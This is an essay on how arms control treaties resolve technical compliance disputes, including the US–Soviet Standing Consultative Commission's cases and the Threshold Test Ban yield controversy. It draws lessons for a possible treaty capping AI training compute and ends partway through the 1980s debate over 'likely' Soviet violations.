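# Treaty bodies for resolving technical compliance disputes, and what they offer an AI agreement

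## What a compliance body does, and why AI limits raise the question

Governments that sign arms control treaties often disagree later about whether one of them has broken a limit. Many of these treaties therefore set up a compliance body, a standing organ that takes up such questions. The United States and the Soviet Union created an early one, the Standing Consultative Commission, in 1972, and repeated the arrangement in later nuclear treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a larger system. Its member states elect a 41-member council at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the OPCW also has its own inspectors.

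Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe most of the issues that reach the US–Russian commissions as technical matters that an explanation or a change of procedure can settle. The same commissions also handle serious accusations, which are what test the arrangement.

People who want an international agreement to limit AI development have begun to study this record. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security agreements for lessons. One reason for this interest is that an AI agreement would probably include a cap on the computation used to train a model. Developers can improve a model in several ways that may not count toward such a cap, and somebody would have to decide whether they do.

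### Monitoring, verification and compliance resolution

Suppose a satellite photographs a new structure at a missile base. Collecting facts like this is monitoring. Analysts and then officials work out whether the structure is a launcher under the treaty, and whether it puts the other side over its limit. Judging the facts against the treaty text is verification. If they conclude that the other side is over its limit, their government has to choose what to do. That choice and the talks that follow are compliance resolution.

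Usage in the field is looser than this. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats monitoring as a part of verification. Woolf's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), written for the Congressional Research Service, lists five components: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Analysis and evaluation together make up verification in the satellite example, where officials compare the facts with the treaty language.

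The nuclear powers have mostly monitored each other through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote collection. UNIDIR says the phrase is also a euphemism for everything a government knows, whatever intelligence method produced it, and that negotiators have tended to avoid defining it. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI thought this was a mistake. The negotiators of the 1970s treaties defined even an "independently targetable warhead" in meticulous detail, but they did not define national technical means, on which all their verification depended. In SIPRI's view, that omission "virtually guarantees misunderstanding and political friction".

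Other monitoring needs the cooperation of the state under scrutiny. Parties exchange data, notify each other of movements and admit inspectors on a schedule. The most contentious tool is the challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another party's request. According to UNIDIR, states had seldom used it as of 2003, perhaps because requesting one implies an accusation.

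Woolf calls the evaluation stage of verification "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because the data nearly always leave gaps and the treaty text may not say clearly which activities it allows. Under the US–Russian treaties, each government judges compliance for itself. It may then publish a national compliance report, which gives its verdict on whether others are keeping their agreements.

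None of this works without agreed definitions. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia promised to hold no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each by the end of 2012, but they never agreed on what counted as one. Woolf explains that each side declared a figure by its own method, and the other had no means of confirming it. Inspections continued under an older treaty, but they did not help much because the two sides had no common definition to judge the findings against.

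A compliance dispute can end with the accused party explaining itself or quietly correcting the problem. If it does neither, the other side can change its own forces to cancel out the advantage or, at the extreme, leave the treaty. UNIDIR wants a compliance process that, before disputes get that far, separates real concerns from allegations made for political effect, minor breaches from substantial ones, and accidents from deliberate cheating. The aim is to keep small or ambiguous matters from growing into political crises that damage the treaty, while still dealing firmly with large ones.

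### What the parties argue about

Some disputes are about what happened. The United States accused Russia of testing the 9M729 cruise missile to a range that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty prohibited, and Russia denied that the missile could fly that far.

Other disputes are about what the text means. The SALT II treaty of 1979 prohibited each side from hiding telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight, when doing so would "impede verification". The negotiators did not list which data verification required, so the country running the test decided what it could encrypt, and the country monitoring the test could not point to a line in the treaty when it objected.

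A third kind of dispute concerns technology that the treaty text did not foresee. Wasil and colleagues write, for example, that New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, had to adapt to hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound.

Disputes over facts, the meaning of treaty terms, and new technology need different remedies. More data or an inspection can settle a dispute about a missile's range, if the accused party allows it. Satellite photographs can't establish what "impede" means, so the parties need an agreed statement, a text they adopt together to fix how a treaty term is to be read or carried out. A new technology may require an amendment, or a compliance body with enough authority to extend the existing rules to it.

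Real cases are messier because an accused government can make several arguments at once. In the 1980s, the United States objected to a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to Podvig and Woolf, the Soviet side replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space (a claim of fact) and also that the site lay on the country's "periphery", which depended on how that word was defined.

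Treaty drafters can try to prevent disputes about meaning by setting a bright-line threshold, a numerical limit or flat ban meant to leave nothing to judgment. Or they can accept that borderline cases will arise and grant commission discretion, the power for the compliance body to decide those cases or change definitions. Most treaties combine the two. Ingenious people will find things that a threshold does not cover, and whoever holds discretion can be outvoted, blocked or captured.

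### Who sits on the body, and who decides

The simplest form is the consultative commission, which consists of the parties' own delegations and acts only by agreement. In the US–Russian versions, diplomats and technical staff meet in private so they can speak more frankly than they would in front of reporters. In the commission for the 1991 START treaty, both countries had to accept any resolution or interpretation, as Wasil and colleagues describe. UNIDIR notes that the powers of some commissions may extend to amending the treaty or agreeing how to interpret its provisions.

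The weakness of a consultative commission is that none of its members is neutral and the accused party can veto any finding against it. If relations are bad, the commission deadlocks and the aggrieved side can only act alone. Podvig and Woolf argue that success has depended mainly on whether both governments still wanted arms control. When they did, technical staff could devise a compromise even while the two sides disagreed about the technical facts. A commission therefore seems to help willing parties settle but to provide very little leverage over an unwilling one.

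Treaties with many parties tend to use an executive council, a body of elected or named member states that has a technical staff and may be able to decide by vote. Examples include the OPCW council and the 35-member Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear inspections. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of the board's seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's wider membership elects the other 22. An accused state has at most one vote in such a council and cannot block a decision by itself.

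The voting rule can then determine whether an inspection takes place. UNIDIR describes two such rules for challenge inspections. Under a "red light" rule, the inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, while a "green light" rule requires the council's approval first. If the council cannot reach a decision, the inspection goes ahead under the "red light" rule but not under the "green light" rule.

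A council is also one stage in a process of escalation. Staff may raise a small discrepancy directly with the state concerned, and the head of the organisation can take up something more serious. After that, the matter can go to the council, then to the full conference of member states and, in the gravest cases, to the United Nations Security Council. The Security Council's decisions bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, so it is unlikely to act against a great power or its allies.

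The remaining option is a court or an arbitrator, an outsider whose ruling the parties have promised to accept. Several treaties mention the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. But as of 2003, UNIDIR found that the IAEA was the only multilateral disarmament body whose statute made referral of unresolved disputes compulsory. Elsewhere, both sides generally had to consent. The US–Russian nuclear treaties have no outside adjudicator. One likely reason is that a government that learned of a violation from a secret satellite may not want to show a judge how good the satellite is.

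### Training compute, and what it leaves out

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by repeatedly showing it data and adjusting the parameters to improve its outputs. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

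For language models there is a handy approximation. Each parameter costs about two operations when the model processes a token (a word or piece of a word), and about four more when the training software works out the correction. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement under which that run would need approval and monitoring, and a run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.

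Computation on this scale suits a treaty because, unlike an idea, it leaves physical traces. Scher and colleagues stress that frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models, takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors could in principle locate and monitor.

Developers usually keep training a model after the first large training run, and this later training is called post-training. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller or more specialised body of data. For example, a firm might fine-tune a general model on fifty thousand annotated contracts so that it drafts contracts better.

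Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. A developer might have a strong model write solutions to a million mathematics problems, then train a small model on those solutions. The small model picks up part of the strong model's skill for a fraction of the cost.

Scaffolding is software around a model, such as tools, memory or loops, that increases what the model can do without changing its parameters. A model with a web browser, a place to keep notes and a program that makes it try again whenever its code fails can finish jobs that it could not finish in a single reply. Scaffolding can also organize copies of a model into a team, with one planning and the rest carrying out the plan.

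Inference is the ordinary use of a trained model, and inference scaling means using more computation at that stage to get better results. The model might reason for an hour instead of ten seconds, or attempt a problem a thousand times and submit the answer it reaches most often.

Suppose a treaty's only rule is a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer trains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and later fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²³. The threshold alone doesn't determine whether this is two lawful runs or one unlawful run of 1.1 × 10²⁴. Another developer spends 5 × 10²² FLOP on a small model but distils it from a large one that took 5 × 10²⁵ to train before the treaty began. The treaty would also need to define whether any of the large model's compute counts towards the small model's total. Scaffolding adds no training compute, so a model that posed little danger when the treaty was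 signed can become considerably more dangerous without anyone coming near the cap. With inference scaling, 10²⁴ FLOP would let the 10-billion-parameter model above produce some 50 trillion tokens. None of that is training, but if the developer keeps the best answers and trains on them, the compute used to produce them starts to look like part of a training run.

A careful draft would include counting rules for many of these cases, but the rules would still have to keep up with the field. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data rapidly raise the capability developers can get from a fixed amount of training compute, so an unchanged cap gets looser every year. They would allow the parties to change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, so a body would have to decide when to change them and by how much.

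### Whether any such treaty exists

No treaty limiting frontier AI development is in force as of early December 2026. The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention. According to the Council of Europe (2026), the convention instead aims to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and had 21 signatories in June.

Even that convention has not taken effect. According to the consultancy BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, it needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a wait of at least three months. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed one ratification, by the European Union.

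The United States and China have agreed on some AI measures short of a treaty limit. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two governments have also opened a dialogue on AI risks, which covers model testing and serious incidents. The dialogue does not commit them to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

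## The Standing Consultative Commission, 1972–1980

American and Soviet negotiators opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969 and agreed within weeks that any treaty would need a permanent body for questions about compliance. The first round, SALT I, ended with two agreements on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, restricted defences against long-range missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and capped the launchers on submarines. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty provided for the Standing Consultative Commission, and Article VI of the Interim Agreement required the parties to use the same commission.

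Most of the public record of the commission's early cases comes from the American side. The fullest source is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the declassified transcript of a secret hearing with Sidney Graybeal, US commissioner from 1973 to 1976, and his successor, Robert Buchheim. The committee printed it with a July 1979 State Department report on the questions each side had raised. The Carter administration was then asking the Senate to approve a second treaty, SALT II, so it had a motive to present Soviet compliance favourably. But President Ford's advisers had reached much the same conclusions in secret in 1975.

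### Article XIII

The article listed seven things for the parties to do within the commission:

- (a) consider questions about compliance, and also "related situations which may be considered ambiguous";
- (b) provide "on a voluntary basis" the information that either party considers necessary for confidence in compliance;
- (c) consider cases of unintended interference with national technical means;
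- (d) consider changes in the strategic situation that affect the treaty;
- (e) agree on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling ABM systems where the treaty required it;
- (f) consider proposals to make the treaty more viable, including amendments;
- (g) consider proposals for further limits on strategic arms.

A second paragraph allowed the parties to write the commission's regulations and amend them later.

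The words about ambiguous situations were useful because they let a government ask about a strange new silo without first alleging a breach. Graybeal told the senators that both halves of clause (a) had led to exchanges. Clause (b) is weaker than it looks because each party chose what information to hand over, and the commission had no inspectors to check it. The article did not empower the commission to rule on complaints.

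The drafters also gave the commission a role in handling future technology. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Agreed Statement D obliged the parties to discuss specific limits in the commission if anyone created ABM systems based on other physical principles, such as lasers.

### How the commission worked

The two governments formally set up the commission in December 1972, and it first met in Geneva on 30 May 1973. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, who brought whatever staff and advisers they needed. They met at least twice a year, and either commissioner could ask for an extra session. Graybeal, the US commissioner, was a civilian who had spent fourteen years in missile and space intelligence, and his deputy was an Air Force general. The Soviet commissioner was a general, G. I. Ustinov,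 and his deputy was a diplomat, Victor Karpov.

Under the regulations, the commissioners took turns presiding and told each other the topics in advance when they could. They had to keep the proceedings private unless both consented to publication. The regulations contained no voting rule because the commission, like others of its kind, acted only by agreement.

Both delegations also worked under instructions from home. According to the minutes in the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), at the end of the third session Karpov telephoned Graybeal at 10:30 at night to say that he had heard from Moscow. The two sides met at eleven and settled a paragraph about which shipyards could dismantle old submarines. They broke to finish the typing and returned in the small hours to initial the documents. Graybeal proposed telling the press how long the meetings had lasted but not the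 time of day, to avoid speculation.

The documents they initialled that night, which the two foreign ministers signed in Moscow two weeks later, set out detailed procedures for getting rid of old weapons. When a new missile submarine replaced old land-based launchers, the owner had to finish dismantling those launchers within four months of the submarine's first sea trial. Crews had to remove a silo's door, rails and launch tube, then leave the hole open for six months before filling it with earth. The procedures were meant to make rebuilding a scrapped launcher take about as long as building a new one, and to make any attempt visible to satellites. Only the Soviets had launchers to scrap under these rules. Graybeal estimated that the United States got about 80 per cent of what it had asked for.

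Work like this took up most of the commission's time. Buchheim told the senators that compliance questions occupied only a small fraction of it.

On the American side, a compliance question went through several committees before anyone raised it in Geneva. The process is described in a Pentagon paper that Connor (1976), in *SALT Compliance*, returned to the national security adviser with Ford's comment that it "may answer responsible critics". Intelligence analysts compared what they had seen with the text of the agreements, and a small number of officials read the result. A working group from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the arms control agency and the National Security Council staff then judged whether there was a compliance question at all. If the matter was important, or the group could not agree, it went to a senior committee called the Verification Panel. The president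 made the final decision in every case. He could send the question to the commission or use ordinary diplomatic channels, and his instructions determined what the American delegation would say.

Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether there were written criteria for these decisions. Buchheim thought that, beyond common sense, the process was ad hoc and should be. He said the government should avoid exposing its intelligence sources, raising trivia, or spending more intelligence effort on a question than the answer was worth. An American commissioner also could not simply ask what the Soviets were doing at some site, "because that would lead to madness". The query had to relate to the terms of an agreement.

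Soviet procedure is harder to reconstruct. Graybeal gathered from the replies and from Ustinov's hints that sensitive questions went to the top of the Soviet leadership.

### Disputes over silos and launchers

Neither side brought a compliance complaint to the commission until January 1975, when the commission held a special session at the United States' request. Several of the disputes were already well advanced by then.

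One compliance dispute began in early 1973, when American satellites found the Soviets digging new silos at their missile bases. The Interim Agreement prohibited new ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, so the silos would clearly violate it if they were for missiles. President Nixon raised the matter with Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that June. The Soviets answered that the silos were launch-control posts and that American satellites could confirm this.

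American analysts came to agree, but they worried that the Soviets could convert the silos into launchers. The silos had doors that opened quickly, and the old command posts were still standing. If the Soviets built one of these silos for every group of missiles and later converted them all, they would gain about 150 launchers. Kissinger (1975) explained to Ford in *Meeting of the National Security Council* that the United States had told the commission it would be satisfied if the Soviets destroyed the old posts and changed the door design. The Soviets did neither. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought building the silos would be an odd way to cheat, since the Soviets were also paying for tunnels, underground buildings and a great deal of electronics.

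The United States dropped the matter in early 1977, some four years after the first sighting, because by then it was satisfied that the silos were in use as command posts. The commission gave the Americans a place to raise the question, but they answered it with their own intelligence. Nobody could prove that the silos would never be converted to hold missiles, and the CIA's Carl Duckett complained that Senator Henry Jackson, the leading critic of SALT in Congress, wanted such proof.

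The Soviets also complained about US shelters over missile silos, which they called concealment. Both 1972 agreements prohibited "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means", though neither side had to change its existing construction practices. The US Air Force had put small shelters over its Minuteman silos during construction work since 1962, and in 1973 it began using much larger ones, of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were in place at a time, each for ten days to four weeks. The United States replied that the shelters' only purpose was to keep the weather off.

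In private the Americans were less comfortable. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1975), Kissinger admitted that "all hell would break loose" if the Soviets did the same thing. General Brown offered to have the roofs taken off in daylight and good weather, for about $750,000. The United States did not act until early 1977, when it cut the shelters to roughly half their size. The Soviets said they still could not see properly. In May 1979 the United States stopped using the shelters, and the two sides wrote a ban on them into SALT II. Graybeal considered this the only legitimate complaint the Soviets made, and it took them six years to get a full remedy. The United States changed its conduct while insisting that it had done nothing wrong, which would probably have been harder after a public accusation.

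The clearest breach of the decade was a missed deadline for dismantling missile launchers. The Soviets could have more than 740 missile launchers on submarines only if they dismantled older launchers to compensate. By early 1976 they had 51 to dismantle and would clearly miss the four-month deadline on most of them. Before the Americans could complain, the Soviets admitted that 41 were late. They promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until then. The State Department reported that they met both conditions.

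Newspaper columnist Jack Anderson, however, alleged that the Soviets had lied about the June date and had kept dismantling until October. Graybeal and Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that the Soviets had never had too many working launchers, because a silo becomes unable to fire a missile long before crews finish dismantling it. The government deleted much of this exchange before publication, so the transcript does not fully refute Anderson's charge about the dates. Graybeal readily called the missed deadline a "clear violation" of the commission's procedures, and the only one he knew of. When Muskie asked whether this was a breach of the treaty or a technicality, McCrory left the question to the lawyers. Graybeal said the procedures bound both countries as firmly as any other international agreement.

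The Interim Agreement set no deadline for dismantling. The commission set one in 1974, which left the Soviets little to argue about two years later. Howard Stoertz, an intelligence official at the hearing, thought the admission must have been difficult for them and must have needed approval from the highest level.

### The SS-19

The commission did much worse with the SS-19 missile. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the negotiators never agreed on what a heavy missile was. They agreed only that silos could not grow by more than 10 to 15 per cent. On the last day of talks, the American delegation declared that it would treat as heavy any missile "significantly greater" in volume than the largest existing light one. The Soviets made clear they did not accept this.

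The Soviets then built the SS-19, which had about 50 per cent more volume than the SS-11, the light missile it followed. It fitted in the permitted silos because it used the space better. The United States raised the matter at the Commission's special session in January 1975. The Soviet delegation replied that the agreement limited launchers, not missiles, and that the two sides had dealt with the question in 1972. By April the commissioners had agreed to leave the matter to the SALT II negotiators, and the Soviets went on deploying the SS-19 in the meantime. The negotiators eventually defined a heavy missile by its weight at launch and the weight it could carry, and wrote a five per cent rule for deciding when a modified missile counted as a new type.

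Ford's advisers knew they had no legal case. Kissinger said at the March 1975 meeting that what the Soviets were doing was legal. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, said that unilateral statements "make you feel good, but not much else". He pointed out that a large new American missile would violate the American statement, since the United States was the only country that had accepted it.

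The commission could not make up for the negotiators' failure to get a definition. Graybeal added a practical reason for moving the subject elsewhere, which was that with two sets of negotiators working on one issue, the United States was "likely to buy the same horse twice".

### The SA-5 radar and the 1978 agreed statement

The SA-5 was a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system. The United States feared that the Soviets would gradually upgrade such systems until they could shoot down ballistic missiles, and so acquire a national missile defence without openly building one. Article VI of the ABM Treaty therefore prohibited both sides from giving non-ABM radars and missiles an ABM capability, and from testing them "in an ABM mode", a phrase the treaty did not define.

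In April 1972 the American delegation stated its own view that a radar would count as tested in an ABM mode if, for example, it measured a target vehicle re-entering the atmosphere on the path of a strategic missile. The Americans exempted radars that a test range uses for safety or instrumentation (measuring what happens during a test). According to a text published by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet delegation stated on 5 May 1972 that the treaty did not limit such uses of non-ABM radars. Both sides had now put the exemption on record without defining it.

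In 1973 American intelligence began to pick up a signal like that of the SA-5 radar during Soviet missile tests. In April 1974 analysts connected it with missiles in flight and re-entry, and by early 1975 they were reasonably confident that the radar was tracking the missiles. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, called it "the closest thing to a technical violation we have". But if the Soviets were using the radar as an instrument, the American statement of 1972 allowed it. Schlesinger called the case a "true ambiguity".

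The United States raised the matter late in the special session, in February 1975. At the next session, which began in March, the Soviets denied testing any air defence radar in an ABM mode and said this one was there for instrumentation. American sensors did not detect the radar's signal during any missile test after late February. In late April the US delegation said it assumed both sides now agreed that such use of an operational air defence radar would be inconsistent with the treaty. It also said it was willing to close the matter. The Soviets later said the issue was settled.

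This was one of the commission's quickest results, with less than three months between the complaint and its closing. The timing suggests that the commission stopped the activity, but the Soviets may simply have finished a series of measurements. The Pentagon paper that Connor returned left open whether they had been using the radar as an instrument or taking a first step towards upgrading the SA-5. The State Department noted that an effective upgrade would have needed much more testing and visible changes to the rest of the system.

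The treaty was still ambiguous, however. Graybeal told the senators that the American exemption may have "hurt us", since the Soviets had cited it in their defence, and that the government had needed to get the point clarified. The commission discussed the meaning of several ABM Treaty provisions in 1977 and 1978. On 1 November 1978 the two commissioners initialled an agreed statement covering the term "tested in an ABM mode", and it took effect the same day.

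In *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, Buchheim (1978) read out the accompanying understandings, and Ustinov (1978) made a matching declaration for the Soviet side in *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov*. The understandings kept the exemption for instrumentation radars but confined it to radars "constructed and used only" for that purpose. They also set out where such radars could be located, depending on whether a radar was a phased array, which steers its beam electronically, and on its "potential", meaning its power multiplied by the area of its antenna.

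| Instrumentation radar | Where it could stand |
|---|---|
| Phased array, potential above three million | ABM test ranges only |
| Phased array, potential of three million or less, measuring strategic missiles in flight | ABM test ranges, or places where test missiles come down |
| Phased array, potential of three million or less, not measuring such missiles | Anywhere consistent with the treaty |
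| Any other type | Anywhere consistent with the treaty |

The commissioners also dealt with cases where a missile happened to pass through the view of a radar that was doing some other job. Neither side could treat this as a test in an ABM mode. If new ambiguities arose over a particular radar, the parties would bring them back to the commission.

The parties set a good model for resolving disputes when they stopped arguing about what the Soviets had meant to do with one radar and wrote a rule for all radars of that kind. Satellites can observe a large radar's location but not the intentions behind it, so the new conditions let each side check part of the question for itself. The words "constructed and used only" also seem to make it harder to borrow a radar from an air defence system and call it an instrument. Purpose still mattered, which is presumably why the commissioners expected more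 cases. The work took more than three years from the closing of the original complaint, during which both governments wanted a second SALT treaty.

American officials disagreed about how far to go with this sort of precision. Schlesinger concluded in March 1975 that the United States had to specify exactly what it meant in future. Kissinger had just advised Ford that no set of rules could cover every contingency and that "too much detail would only induce each side to work around the rules". He preferred to rely on the commission to deal with problems as they arose. Graybeal agreed partly with each. He thought the two sides had to agree on what a treaty limited, but that if the negotiators of 1972 had defined testing in an ABM mode numerically, the Soviets could have designed tests to fall just outside the definition, whereas vaguer language left the United States freer to object.

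### Criticism and the commissioners' reply

Most of the senators' complaints in 1979 were ultimately about secrecy. Melvin Laird, a former defense secretary, had written in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviets were repeatedly and flagrantly violating the 1972 agreements. The administration replied that the commission had resolved every question satisfactorily. Muskie observed that the public would sooner believe an unanswered specific charge than a general assurance.

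Buchheim conceded that there was no perfect answer to this, but said that privacy had made the exchanges unusually candid. The delegations used the word "cheating" across the table, and the Soviets put up with it because nobody else could hear. "I would not take well to it out in the street," Buchheim said. He added that six congressional committees received every understanding the commission reached. Graybeal noted that the privacy rule gave neither commissioner a veto over what the US government published, and thought that the results of finished discussions might deserve publication.

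The reply about the six committees was weaker than it sounded. Under questioning from Senator John Glenn, the witnesses said that the committees did not get the minutes of the meetings where officials decided what to raise. As far as Buchheim knew, the committees could learn of questions the administration had chosen to drop only through general intelligence reports. Glenn worried that a president who had spent months selling a treaty would be slow to report that the other side was breaking it. Graybeal answered that people who believe in arms control have the strongest reason to raise problems early, because a neglected one will "become a boil and undermine the agreement". This is a sensible view of what officials should do, but it does not guarantee that they will do it. The United States did not raise the SS-19 until 1975, although the Soviets had first tested it in April 1973. Graybeal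 and McCrory attributed the delay partly to the time needed to measure the missile and partly to arguments inside the government.

Another criticism is that a body of two equals will tend to split the difference, and there is some evidence for this. Buchheim said that discussion of compliance was divided almost equally between the two countries' conduct because the Soviets insisted on it. When American complaints piled up, the Soviets raised some of their own, asking, for example, about 177 Atlas and Titan launchers that the United States had abandoned by 1966. Many were privately owned by the time the Soviets asked, and Senator Frank Church knew of one in Idaho that held pesticides. Graybeal thought the Soviets brought up the launchers partly to "keep the scorecard even". The Americans bargained too, offering in early 1975 to modify the Minuteman shelters as part of a wider arrangement to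 clear up other ambiguities. Graybeal told the senators that tying one compliance case to another was a mistake and that each should be judged on its merits.

The commission also had no power to compel either side. The Soviets kept the doors on their command silos and went on deploying the SS-19, and the Americans kept some form of shelter over their silos for six years. Writers at the time doubted that careful legal argument could stop such conduct. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that the crucial terms were undefined because Soviet strategy required it, and that legalistic defences of Soviet conduct could be self-defeating if they ignored the political context.

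Buchheim answered that in every case the United States had raised, either the Soviets had stopped the practice or later information had removed the concern, and that none of the practices had affected the strategic balance. This is roughly true, though the concern about the SS-19 went away only because the United States accepted the missile. Graybeal's explanation was that the Soviets would work to keep compliance questions from undermining the agreements for as long as they thought SALT served their interests. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the commission was particularly active under President Carter and that the Reagan administration heavily played it down after 1981.

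## Numerical limits and worded standards, 1974–1990

Exact numerical limits did not prevent compliance disputes, although they seemed the obvious remedy after the trouble over the SS-19 and the SA-5. Nixon and Brezhnev had already agreed to one in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed on 3 July 1974, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to a yield (explosive energy) of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was unambiguous, but the United States spent most of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of probably breaking it. SALT II, signed in 1979, added two more rules that the governments disputed. One used a five per cent threshold to decide when a missile was new, and the other depended on the word "impede".

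### The 150-kiloton cap

Timerbaev (2007), a member of the Soviet team, recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the delegations left the limit blank for the two leaders to fill in at the summit. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Kissinger raised the figure before the Soviets could respond, because Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of these three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the Americans probably settled on 150 because it would interfere least with their own weapons programme.

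The limit applied from 31 March 1976. The US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990, but both governments said they would observe the limit in the meantime.

Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two sides agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as a violation. According to the text in Knowledge's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, such breaches would still be "a cause for concern", and either party could ask for consultations about them. People came to call this the "whoops" clause. It meant that judging compliance took some judgment despite the treaty's numerical limit, since "slight" is not a number and "unintended" depends on the tester's intent.

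### From a seismogram to a yield

Neither side could observe the other's yields directly. What they could record from abroad was the shaking of the ground. An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. An analyst measures the largest swing in the first few seconds of the signal, divides it by the time one wave takes to pass, takes the logarithm and corrects for distance. The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude. The analyst then works back to the yield with a formula fitted to past explosions of known size:

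magnitude = A + B × log₁₀(yield in kilotons) + bias correction

American seismologists had fitted A and B to US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, so the bias correction allows for different geology elsewhere. The *Executive Summary* of a 1988 study of seismic monitoring by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) explains the problem. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, possibly partly molten, and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, solid rock that transmits seismic waves strongly, so an explosion there looks much larger than the same explosion in Nevada. The Americans had seen the effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion they set off on an Alaskan island.

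The United States kept its values of A and B secret, so take A = 4, B = 0.8 and a bias of 0.4 as round figures for illustration. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons then registers a magnitude of 4 + (0.8 × 2.18) + 0.4, or about 6.14. The yield an analyst reads from it depends on how much of the bias the analyst removes:

| Bias removed | Corrected magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 474 kilotons |
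| Half (0.2) | 5.94 | 267 kilotons |
| All (0.4) | 5.74 | 150 kilotons |

For years, the American monitoring service was roughly in the position shown in the middle row. When the cap took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that ran the seismic network began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviets rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that it needed a bias correction, but recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it wanted to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. Such caution is understandable in a military organisation, but it meant that lawful tests near the limit would tend to look unlawful.

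The readings also had random error. The government described its method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If the analyst has removed only half the bias, the readings in the example scatter around 267 kilotons instead, and about nineteen in twenty exceed 150 and look like violations.

Seismologists could reduce the random error by measuring several kinds of wave from the same explosion and combining the estimates. Three independent estimates, each accurate to within a factor of two, give a combined estimate accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. Averaging does not reduce the bias, because the bias shifts every estimate from a site in the same direction. To correct it, analysts need an explosion of known yield at that site.

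The negotiators had foreseen this, and the treaty's protocol required each side to hand over the yields of two past tests for every geologically distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The Senate twice failed to complete ratification, partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough. The two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988.

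### "Likely" violations

In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet compliance. *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (McClure 1984) reprints it in the Congressional Record. The administration called the evidence on nuclear testing "ambiguous" and said it could not reach a definitive conclusion, but it found that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Senator McClure went further and listed more than 15 tests over the limit, some above 300 kilotons. The Soviets replied that American tests had repeatedly exceeded the limit, which the United States denied.

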